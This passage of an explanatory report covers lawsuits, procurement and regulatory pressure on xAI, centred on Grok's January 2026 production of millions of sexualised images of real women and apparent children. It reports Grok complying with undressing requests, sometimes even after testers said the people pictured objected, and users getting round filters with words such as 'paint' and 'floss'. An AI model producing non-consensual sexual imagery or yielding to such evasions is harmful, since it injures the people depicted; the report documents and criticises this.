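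In March 2026 a federal judge in Texas, Jane Boyle, dismissed the case because X had not shown the kind of harm that competition law covers. X had nevertheless got rid of the alliance. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that some companies had agreed to buy advertising after X threatened to sue them. A company can therefore still gain from a weak case if defendants would rather buy a few million dollars' worth of advertising than spend years in court.

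The Federal Trade Commission has taken X's side on the wider issue. In June 2025, the commission let the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic merge on the condition that they not steer clients' money away from publishers because of the publishers' political views. The agencies can still follow a client's own instructions. A fair argument for such a rule is that a few agencies place much of the world's advertising and could deprive a news outlet they all disliked of advertising revenue. But the rule also discourages agencies from sharing evidence about a site where advertisements regularly appear beside abuse.

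A company that decides by itself to stop advertising on X does not break competition law, but competitors who agree to leave together run a greater risk of breaking it. Campaigners are therefore safer approaching advertisers one at a time, though this is slower and makes it less likely that enough will leave at once.

### Grok in the federal government

A government can refuse to buy a product without proving that it is illegal. It can also demand tests that no private researcher could get. But the US government has continued to buy Grok through each of its scandals.

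On 14 July 2025, less than a week after Grok posted praise of Hitler on X, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received similar contracts. In September the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, agreed to a price of 42 cents per agency for 18 months of access to Grok.

More than 30 groups, led by the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked the White House budget office in August to keep Grok out of federal agencies. They argued that Grok failed the administration's requirement that government AI be truthful and politically neutral. This was a sensible argument because it relied on a rule that officials had written themselves. Public Citizen and others repeated the demand in early 2026, after Grok generated sexualised images.

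The letters don't appear to have stopped any purchase. In January 2026, while several countries were investigating the images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the military's networks, including classified ones. By June the Justice Department was citing the government's need for Grok as a reason to dismiss the NAACP's pollution lawsuit against xAI.

Ending the Grok contracts would also cost xAI little. The civilian agreement brings in almost no revenue at 42 cents per agency, though it may help xAI win other customers. The government has more financial power over xAI's parent company, SpaceX, which got about a fifth of its 2025 revenue from federal agencies. The government can end most contracts at any time.

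But the government needs SpaceX too. When President Trump fell out with Musk in June 2025, he suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Defense Department and NASA couldn't do without most of them. No other company could launch as many satellites or carry astronauts as reliably. Judged by how quickly each could replace the other, the government depends on SpaceX at least as much as SpaceX depends on the government.

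Officials have been more willing to use their buying power to loosen a developer's restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while xAI accepted the department's terms. In February 2026 Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company went to court. Whatever the merits of that dispute, it showed other developers that a federal customer could punish them for having too many safeguards.

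### Business customers

Companies that buy AI models can ask for test results, notice of serious incidents and the right to leave if the developer breaks its promises. Their influence depends on how much of the developer's income comes from them. SpaceX told investors that it had fewer customers for its AI products than some competitors, so losing a large customer could hurt SpaceX more than a similar loss would hurt OpenAI.

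SpaceX's best-known AI customer, however, is Anthropic, a competitor that rents computing power from it and doesn't buy Grok. Anthropic could in principle make a future contract depend on better safeguards for Grok, but it needs scarce chips, and such a demand from a rival would look self-interested. ABC News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% as AI business grows* (2026) reports the company's rapid sales growth by October. The more of that growth comes from renting out data centres, the less SpaceX needs the goodwill of people who use Grok or advertise on X.

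## Lawsuits and compelled disclosure in court

A developer can ignore a customer's questions, but it can lose a lawsuit without a trial if it doesn't respond. People it has harmed can sue without waiting for a regulator, an app store or an investor to act. They can also ask the court to order the company to hand over internal documents, which may contain answers to the questions it ignored.

### What silence costs at each stage

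The table follows a civil suit through an American federal court. Most other countries have similar stages but much narrower discovery.

| Stage | What the person suing has to do | What a silent company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Show a personal injury that the court can remedy | Little, because judges check this themselves |
| Service | Formally deliver the complaint | Default, usually after 21 days without a response |
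| Motion to dismiss | Describe conduct that would break the law if proved | Losing some objections, such as that the case is in the wrong court |
| Discovery | Ask for documents and testimony | Fines, or an order treating disputed facts as proved |
| Injunction | Show a harm that money can't repair | An order based on the other side's evidence alone |
| Trial or settlement | Prove the case or agree terms | Damages set without hearing its side |

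When a company defaults by not responding to a lawsuit, the court generally accepts the complaint's account of what the company did, though the plaintiff may still have to prove the size of the loss. A judge can also impose default on a company that responds but withholds evidence, normally after milder penalties have failed.

The American broadcaster Alex Jones told his audience that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax, and victims' families sued him for defamation in Texas and Connecticut. In 2021 judges in both states found him liable by default because he had repeatedly failed to hand over records. Juries then had only to set the damages, which came to more than $1.4 billion. Jones filed for bankruptcy and kept broadcasting, and three years after the verdicts the families had collected very little.

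A plaintiff who wins by default gets a judgment but few documents, so the public may never learn what the company knew.

Destroying evidence can also count against a company at trial. In 2023 a California judge told jurors they could assume that chat messages Google had failed to preserve would have hurt its defense against Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, and Google lost the case.

### The tobacco files

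Discovery had its greatest success against cigarette makers, but it took more than 40 years. Smokers and their families began suing in 1954 and filed more than 800 claims over the next four decades, but the industry paid them no damages. Juries tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke, and few families could afford a long case. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company won by making its opponents spend all their money.

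In August 1994, Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco companies for consumer fraud and for conspiring to suppress research, so the case depended on what the companies had done rather than on smokers' choices. The judge made the companies produce about 35 million pages, along with the indexes that the companies' lawyers had compiled, which made it possible to search them. He also ordered them to hand over some 39,000 documents that they claimed were confidential legal advice, because that confidentiality doesn't cover communications that helped to further a fraud. In April 1998, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to intervene.

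The documents proved that company scientists had privately accepted the link between smoking and cancer while the industry publicly called it unproven. They also showed that companies had studied how to control the nicotine in cigarettes and researched smokers as young as 14. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

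The companies settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to begin deliberating. They agreed to pay about $6.6 billion over 25 years, stop some kinds of marketing and open the files to the public. That November they settled with 46 other states and accepted nationwide restrictions on advertising. Cigarette prices rose and smoking fell, though taxes and smoking bans also contributed. In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on the files in ruling that the companies had deceived the public for decades. She ordered them to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the first until November 2017.

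The public got the files because Minnesota insisted on it. Normally a confidentiality order limits what each side's lawyers can do with the other side's documents. In January 2026, for example, a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give news publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case. OpenAI had reasonably objected that this threatened its users' privacy, but the publishers' lawyers and experts aren't free to post the conversations online. Researchers who hope to learn from a lawsuit therefore need someone to ask the judge to unseal evidence, or to make publication a term of the settlement.

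### Clearview's American settlements

Clearview AI, the face-search company that left its European fines unpaid, did change some practices after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued it in Illinois in 2020. An Illinois law requires companies to get consent before collecting a person's faceprint, and lets people sue without proving that they lost money. Clearview argued that the right to free speech protected its analysis of public photographs. A judge rejected that defence in 2021, and the company settled in May 2022 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to:

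- stop offering its face database to most private companies and individuals anywhere in the United States;
- stay out of Illinois state and local government, including the police, for five years;
- stop giving individual police officers free trials without their employers' approval;
- let Illinois residents block searches for their faces, and spend $50,000 advertising this.

Clearview had told a court in 2020 that it was already cancelling private companies' accounts, so the nationwide limit was a modest concession. But the settlement made binding a promise that Clearview could have withdrawn. The company continued its main business, selling searches to police elsewhere, and kept collecting photographs. By its own count, its database grew from about 20 billion images in 2022 to more than 50 billion within three years.

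In a separate group of class actions, Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so it offered the people whose faces it had collected a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million. They would get money if Clearview was sold or went public, or if a court-appointed official chose to claim a share of its revenue instead. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, partly because the deal did nothing to restrict Clearview's conduct. It would also have given the victims a financial interest in the growth of a company that was still collecting their photographs. A judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but an appeals court threw it out in July 2026.

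### Character.AI

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in a Florida federal court over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself after months of intimate conversations with one of its chatbots. She argued that the app was a defectively designed product and that the company had failed to warn families of its dangers. Character.AI replied that the chatbot's words were protected speech.

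Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She wasn't prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed product-liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. Her ruling exposed Character.AI and Google, which had close business ties to Character.AI, to discovery and a trial. It didn't establish that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death.

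Other families sued. In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and the ban took effect that November, 13 months after Garcia sued. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company also faced inquiries from the FTC and several states. In January 2026 it settled with the families before any trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was to blame.

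Litigation can also weaken a company without making its product safer. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company then tried to hide who was behind one bidder for its app and users' data until a judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors. Legal fees contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company was also spending more on running its chatbots than it earned, as Harrison Dupré notes in a later article.

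Forty attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Oregon secured an independent monitor to review the proposed sale of users' data (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Department of Justice, 2026) reports that the sale involves more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors.

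The company went ahead with the auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Octave's bidding company as the buyer of the app, brand and models, for more than $32 million. Character.ai's chief executive said the new owner was committed to safety. That assurance is much weaker than a court order, and the families' settlements don't appear to have led to an order that binds a buyer.

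### Private claims over Grok

Since January 2026, people in three countries have taken xAI to court, mostly over sexualised images made with Grok.

| Who sued | When | Where | Main legal claim | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair | January | New York | Public nuisance | Judge moved the case to Texas |
| Anonymous people in altered images | January | California | Failure to install safeguards | Case stays in California |
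| Offlimits, a Dutch foundation | February | Amsterdam | Privacy and injury law | Injunction with daily penalties |
| Austin Skaggs | May | California | Sharing users' private queries | Case stays in California |
| Jess Asato | June | London | Misuse of private information | No ruling |
| An abuse survivor | August | California | Training on abusive images | No ruling |
| Virginia and Oregon | November | Each state | Consumer protection | Newly filed |
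| New Mexico | About 1 December | New Mexico | Consumer protection | Newly filed |

St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, alleges that Grok made nude pictures of her, some from childhood photographs. Her lawyer told Ars Technica that it is hard to make a company change a product through a lawsuit (*Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*). St. Clair therefore calls Grok a public nuisance, a claim that can let a judge order changes that also protect other people. But the judge refused her emergency relief within days (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026).

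xAI fought back almost at once by suing St. Clair in Texas for breaking its terms of service. Musk's representatives didn't answer specific questions from Fortune (2026), so the company was silent towards the press while arguing energetically in court. In August it was still asking the Texas court to keep its case against her alive, as Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports.

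The California class action, filed on 23 January, accuses xAI of knowingly profiting from technology that endangered women and girls (Bloomberg Government, *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, 2026). Three of the four plaintiffs say they reported altered images to X (KQED, *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, 2026). xAI asked the judge to make the plaintiffs reveal their names, but he refused because he found their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, 2026). In September he refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

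A class action filed in August makes the more serious accusation that xAI reused abusive images Grok had generated to train it further (Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*). Only discovery or an insider could show whether this is true.

Asato, a Labour member of the British parliament, filed her High Court claim on 3 June after users had Grok make sexualised pictures and a violent video of her. She relies on data-protection law and misuse of private information. British courts have not yet decided whether a developer is liable for pictures its users request (Stanciuc, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, 2026). Asato wants damages and an acknowledgement that what happened was unlawful. She has also asked for an order that xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026).

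### The Amsterdam injunction

The Dutch case has produced the strongest order against xAI so far, and xAI lost one of its defences because it had not replied to a letter before the suit. Offlimits, which campaigns against online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and two X companies on 4 February 2026 demanding that they stop Grok from undressing people in images without their consent and from making child abuse images. It got no reply and served a summons on 24 February. The companies' lawyers replied on 6 March, six days before the hearing.

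Dutch law lets a foundation sue on behalf of other people without naming them, provided it first tries to negotiate a settlement. The companies argued that Offlimits hadn't tried hard enough. The judge rejected this in the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), noting that the companies initially didn't answer Offlimits' letter.

Offlimits argued that Grok processes personal data unlawfully when it undresses a real person, and that making child abuse images breaks Dutch law even if the child is fictional. The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and had installed effective safeguards. On 9 March, three days after the letter from the companies' lawyers, Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a real man and got Grok to make a video of him undressing. The judge found the defence inconsistent because the companies claimed that Grok couldn't produce abuse images but also that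 nobody could guarantee complete compliance.

On 26 March, 50 days after the unanswered letter, the judge banned xAI from providing these functions in the Netherlands and banned X from offering Grok while it breached the order. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the companies must also tell Offlimits in writing how they have complied. This is unusually close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a court made a developer explain itself to a campaign group it had ignored.

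The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports a cap of €10 million for each company, which a company would reach after 100 days. A business the size of SpaceX could afford that. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban effectively applies worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives, but xAI could start checking. The companies' written explanation doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't easily judge whether they have complied.

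Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, calls this the first binding European injunction of its kind and reports that Offlimits sued because regulators were moving too slowly. Offlimits, a small organisation with a good test, was much faster than the regulators in this case.

### The states' lawsuits

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November 2026 under their consumer-protection laws. A state can bring such a case without finding a victim willing to sue. Virginia accuses the companies of removing industry-standard safeguards and of misleading the public in January about new limits on editing pictures of real people. It says Grok's standalone app and website still allowed such editing.

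Virginia cites xAI's published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" as necessarily meaning a minor. Rankin notes that both states also rely heavily on journalists' investigations. Reporters who got no useful answers from xAI therefore helped build cases to which the company must now respond.

Virginia is seeking an injunction, the return of any improper profits and $2,500 for each wilful violation. A court would have to count 200,000 violations for those penalties to reach $500 million. The claim about misleading statements gives companies a reason to stay silent, because promising a fix and not delivering it gives the state evidence of deception. But xAI can't use silence as a defence, because the states also object to how it designed and marketed Grok.

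New Mexico's lawsuit also relies on consumer-protection law and names Musk personally, along with xAI and SpaceX (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). xAI responded to the Virginia and Oregon cases by blaming "bad actors" for misusing its tool. No court has yet ruled on any of the three states' claims.

### xAI's suit against a user

xAI made the same argument in July 2026, when it sued one of its users in Texas for allegedly making child abuse images with Grok. The man was already facing criminal charges. xAI's legal claim is simple: he agreed to terms that forbid such images and broke them. It wants damages and a permanent injunction. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that this is thought to be the first case by an AI company against a user over what its own model produced.

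If the man did what xAI alleges, xAI has good reason to sue him, and the suit may deter other users. The suit also supports xAI's position elsewhere that the person who writes the prompt is responsible, but a court can hold both that person and xAI responsible. xAI says the man designed his prompts to defeat its safeguards, which raises the question of how easily he did so.

### Section 230 and free speech

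American internet companies' best-known defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996. It generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. If a user posts an abusive photograph on X, the law usually protects X from a civil suit over the post, but it doesn't protect a company that helped to create the material.

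xAI has a weaker claim to this protection when Grok draws the picture. It could argue that the user supplied the photograph and the idea, but Grok did the undressing. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces. Character.AI didn't rely on it when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss Garcia's case. No federal appeals court appears to have settled the question.

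Section 230 is still a serious obstacle to suing intermediaries. In September 2026 a California judge relied on it to dismiss a class action against Google over fraudulent investment apps in its store, though the plaintiffs may revise their claims (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). App stores may therefore worry less about being sued than the developers of harmful apps do.

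Developers also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers their models' output. xAI used this argument in July to challenge Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, the first such state law (Stan, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US 'nudify' ban*). The judge asked why xAI had waited three months if the matter was urgent. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) calls the question fair but argues that the law is too broad, a legitimate worry because a badly written ban could also catch lawful tools. In September the judge refused to suspend the law, finding that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state (Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). He hasn't given a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

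### Terms of service

A company can use its terms of service to decide where people may sue it, or to keep them out of court. An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private decision-maker, usually with less discovery, no jury and no public hearing. In September 2025, a mother told a Senate committee that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She also said the company had argued that it owed her at most $100. The company denied claiming such a limit.

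xAI's terms send lawsuits to courts in northern Texas. X's terms do too, although the company's headquarters is in a different federal district. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told KQED that this was "a form of judge shopping". A company may have a fair reason to want all its cases in one place, but that doesn't explain the choice of this one.

Whether a court enforces the clause can depend on how clearly the website shows users the terms. In August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to send Skaggs's case to Texas, though she hasn't yet ruled on his claim that xAI discloses Grok users' private queries to other companies. She found that users could easily miss xAI's notice about its terms, which was in small grey and white text at the bottom of a black screen (PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026)). St. Clair lost the same argument because she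 conceded that she had seen the terms. xAI can avoid the problem with future users by having them tick a box to accept the terms.

Failing to respond can hurt the plaintiff as well. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp* (2026), a judge in California moved the case to Texas after the plaintiff failed to answer X's request. A large company can file many motions, and a plaintiff without a lawyer may miss a deadline to respond.

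### Causation and secret settlements

Someone who sues also has to prove that the product caused the harm. This is fairly easy when Grok posts an altered picture under its own name. It is much harder after a suicide, because the company can blame depression, family trouble or other websites. Internal documents can help by showing that the company had linked its product to similar harm, but lawyers often need expensive discovery to learn whether such documents exist.

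Many cases end before that. Character.AI didn't disclose what it paid the families to settle, and whatever their lawyers learned in discovery may stay confidential. A family can have good reasons to accept such terms, including quick payment and a dead child's privacy, but the next family has to start again with much less evidence. Attorneys general are better placed to insist on publication, as Minnesota did, because they don't need the money for medical bills or rent.

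### Operators nobody can find

A court can't try a case against a company that nobody can identify. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, naming several of them with placeholders because he didn't know who they were. By June 2025 one company had settled for $100,000 and ten sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. The suit was useful, but new sites are cheap to set up.

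In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued over ClothOff, an app that a classmate had allegedly used to digitally undress her in a photograph. A Yale Law School clinic helped her bring the case. The company behind the app was registered in the British Virgin Islands, and the clinic believed the operators were in Belarus. Months later, her lawyers were still trying to serve them with the complaint.

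If the developer never responds, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, but she may not find any money to collect. The judgment could still be useful with app stores, web hosts and payment firms, which would find it harder to refuse someone who already had a court order. Google refused to remove DeepSeek's app when a German regulator complained, but no court had ruled in that case.

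## Grok's image scandal, with many pressures at once

In January 2026 regulators, foreign governments, app stores, researchers and victims all pressed xAI because Grok was altering photographs of real women and children to undress or sexualise them. Many of the altered images appeared publicly on X. xAI changed the product within weeks, and outsiders measured part of the change.

### From an edit button to a flood

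People could use Grok through the @Grok account on X, which replied publicly, through a private chat window inside X, or through xAI's standalone app and website. The @Grok account had been able to edit pictures since about April 2025, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and then post the result on X.

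X told the Canadian commissioner that it started its crisis protocol on 28 December, soon after it learned of complaints. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. Because a chatbot can write an apology for anything, the post did not explain anything about the company.

On 31 December, three days into the crisis protocol, Elon Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from the @Grok account between that day and 8 January. The account had posted 311,762 in the previous nine days, about a fourteenth as many. The edit button had been available for most of those nine days, so it can't explain the jump by itself. Musk's post probably amplified an existing habit, since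 about half of the images researchers sampled between 25 December and 1 January showed people wearing very little.

The French government called some of the images "clearly illegal" on 2 January, as reported in Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Musk warned the next day that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. X and xAI didn't answer the reporters who counted the images.

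### What the 23,000 figure counts

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual. They used different definitions and slightly different dates.

| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January |
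| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised men, women or children | Sexualised women |
| Share of images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | 3 million | 1.8 million |

The most quoted number, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that X had sued over earlier research. The center found 101 such images in a sample of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in those 11 days. Each sampled image represents about 231 posted images, which gives the total of 23,338 reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With so few images found, sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

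Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports that an AI model sorted the images first, and researchers then checked every image of a child by hand. They counted cartoons separately, estimating another 9,900. They classed an image as sexualised if it looked like a photograph and showed a sexual pose or situation, sexual fluids, or someone in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the researchers didn't look at the prompts, so they couldn't distinguish altered photographs of real people from images Grok had generated from scratch.

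The figure is therefore an estimate of the photorealistic, sexualised images of apparent children that Grok posted publicly on X. It doesn't show how many real children were affected or how many images were illegal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the count doesn't establish this because laws differ on whether a picture of a child in a bikini qualifies. The figure also excludes everything people made privately on the standalone app.

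Consent is easier to judge from another sample. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies to somebody else's post. This suggests that most users weren't editing photographs of themselves, though it doesn't prove that the people pictured objected.

### The two January restrictions

xAI first limited the @Grok account's image tools to paying users, on 8 January by its own account. The standalone app still made pictures for free, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted. Even on X the limit may have leaked, since The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) says that people without a subscription could still edit images.

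On 14 January X announced that nobody could use the @Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said it would block such images elsewhere on X in countries where they were illegal.

By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images AI Forensics sampled from @Grok showed people in minimal attire, compared with 53% two weeks earlier. The drop suggests that xAI had installed a filter in addition to the paywall, because a paywall reduces the number of users without changing what the rest ask for. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had installed one on 8 January, six days before X's announcement.

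The combined effect on X could have been large. Suppose Grok had been making 100 images a minute, 53 of them showing people in minimal attire. Verified users made about 22% of images before the paywall. If they kept making images at the same rate and a tenth of those showed people in minimal attire, the number would fall from 53 a minute to about 2. But X told the commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. X may have been counting something narrower, but it didn't say how many violations there had been originally.

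X was slower to remove existing images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still on X. Some images that X had removed from posts were still accessible through a direct link.

### Tests after the restrictions

The public account improved much more than the private products did.

| When | Who tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
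| About 20 January | AI Forensics | Most of 2,000 user conversations with Grok contained nudity or sexual activity |
| By 22 January | Conger and colleagues | @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but drew women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits |
| Published 3 February | Nine Reuters reporters | Grok sometimes sexualised people even after the reporters said they hadn't consented |
| June | Wired | Dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still on Grok's website |

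Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes the test that is hardest for xAI to explain away, because the reporters told Grok outright that the people in the pictures objected. A filter that looks only for forbidden words would miss that objection. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* adds that Grok's public account was no longer producing such images in the same volume.

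The AI Forensics result is weaker evidence of how common the problem was. Outsiders can see private conversations only if a user shares the link, and users who do so may not be typical. The images Wired found, described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), show that xAI was still hosting such material in June, though some of it may have been months old.

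xAI and its critics disagree about the standalone app. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended the new filter to the app on 14 January, while Conger and colleagues reported a week later that the restrictions didn't apply there. Both could be partly right if the filter was present but worked badly. The difference matters legally, because Virginia accuses Musk's companies of misleading the public about these limits.

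### Pressure in the days before each change

| Change | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|
| 8 January: @Grok's image tools only for paying users, plus a filter | French complaint, 2 January; Ofcom's first contact with X and AI Forensics' first report, 5 January; EU order to keep documents about Grok, 8 January |
| 14 January: announced limits on pictures of real people | Senators' letter to Apple and Google, 9 January; Indonesia blocked Grok, 10 January; Malaysia blocked it, 11 January; Ofcom opened an inquiry, 12 January; California opened one, 14 January |
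| Late January: further changes to Grok's app | Apple's private threat to remove it; California's cease-and-desist letter, 16 January; EU inquiry, 26 January |
| By June: better detection of minors, and less free image-making in the app | Dutch injunction, 26 March; Canada's preliminary findings |

Ofcom most plausibly prompted the first change, the paywall. It gave X until 9 January to explain itself, and X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X introduced the paywall just before that deadline. But several other governments were complaining that week, and X also had a commercial reason to act. Making fourteen times as many free images uses a lot of computing power, and subscriptions help cover the cost.

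X announced the second change within days of the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, but the blocks may not have caused it. xAI says it had already put the filter on the @Grok account by 8 January. If so, the blocks can't have caused the filter, though they may have sped up its extension to other products or the public announcement. xAI benefits from claiming an early date, but the drop AI Forensics measured by 13 and 14 January makes the claim plausible. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia conditionally lifted its own on 1 February, after X described its safeguards to them.

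California's letter came too late to have prompted the limits announced on 14 January. It was a demand from the attorney general backed by the threat of a lawsuit, not a court order. Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* reports that 35 state attorneys general also asked xAI how it was preventing such images.

xAI fixed Grok's public account first, and the standalone app lagged well behind. Ofcom and the EU had clear authority over X as a social network but much less over the app. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it couldn't investigate the standalone app's creation of illegal images, because British law mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through a search. xAI's uneven cleanup is consistent with a response to regulators, but embarrassment would explain it just as well, since everyone could see what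 the public account posted.

X blocked some images only where they were illegal, which also suggests it was responding to governments. Apple's rules are the same in every country, so blocking images in only some countries wouldn't have satisfied Apple. But Apple is the most likely cause of the later changes to the app, because it was refusing Grok's updates at the time.

Dated internal messages would distinguish between these explanations better than any public timeline. They could show when engineers began work on each limit, who asked for it and which letter that person had just read. If work on the app's filter began the morning after Apple's first rejection, for example, pressure from Apple would be a much more likely explanation than pressure from the EU, which opened its inquiry later.

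Outsiders have almost none of this. Apple's account of its dealings with xAI doesn't date the individual rejections. On 13 January, someone made a freedom of information request to Ofcom for X's first reply, but the reply doesn't appear to be public. The European Commission has the best chance of finding out, because it ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. That order runs only until the end of 2026, so the Commission will need to extend it or have copies by then.

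Even complete records might not reveal a single cause. An executive facing a dozen inquiries may act because of all of them, and nobody can test what would have happened in January with only one.

### xAI's account of "bad actors"

In the November statement quoted by Rankin, xAI said it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse its tool. X and xAI had told the Canadian commissioner in more detail that "adversarial users" got around the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". They said they had searched for such images, suspended accounts and reported some users to the police.

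AI Forensics found that Grok obeyed plain requests, so users didn't need to defeat its safeguards. Some still worked to do so, and Virginia's lawsuit also describes people trading prompts for that purpose. Musk had also advertised the feature with a bikini picture of his own while the crisis protocol was running.

"Promptly" is also an exaggeration. The companies took 11 days from the start of the crisis protocol to introduce their first technical limits, which the commissioner called insufficient and untimely. xAI could have switched off image editing while it built a good filter, which might reasonably take 11 days over a holiday.

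### Canada's findings

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, opened an inquiry on 15 January and published his findings on 11 June. He found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by using people's images for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent, and for a purpose no reasonable person would consider appropriate.

The companies replied that users were responsible for what they made. xAI argued that the person who typed the prompt was the one using the personal information, and that the @Grok account was in many ways "like any other user account on X". The commissioner rejected these arguments because the companies built the tool, ran it and earned money from it.

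The inquiry also obtained documents that journalists had been unable to get. In its privacy assessment, xAI had rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk and hadn't considered that large numbers of people might make them. X didn't update its own assessment to cover Grok's newer image model until March 2026, and then described the scandal as evidence that its incident response worked. xAI said it had no reliable way to count harmful images from the standalone app.

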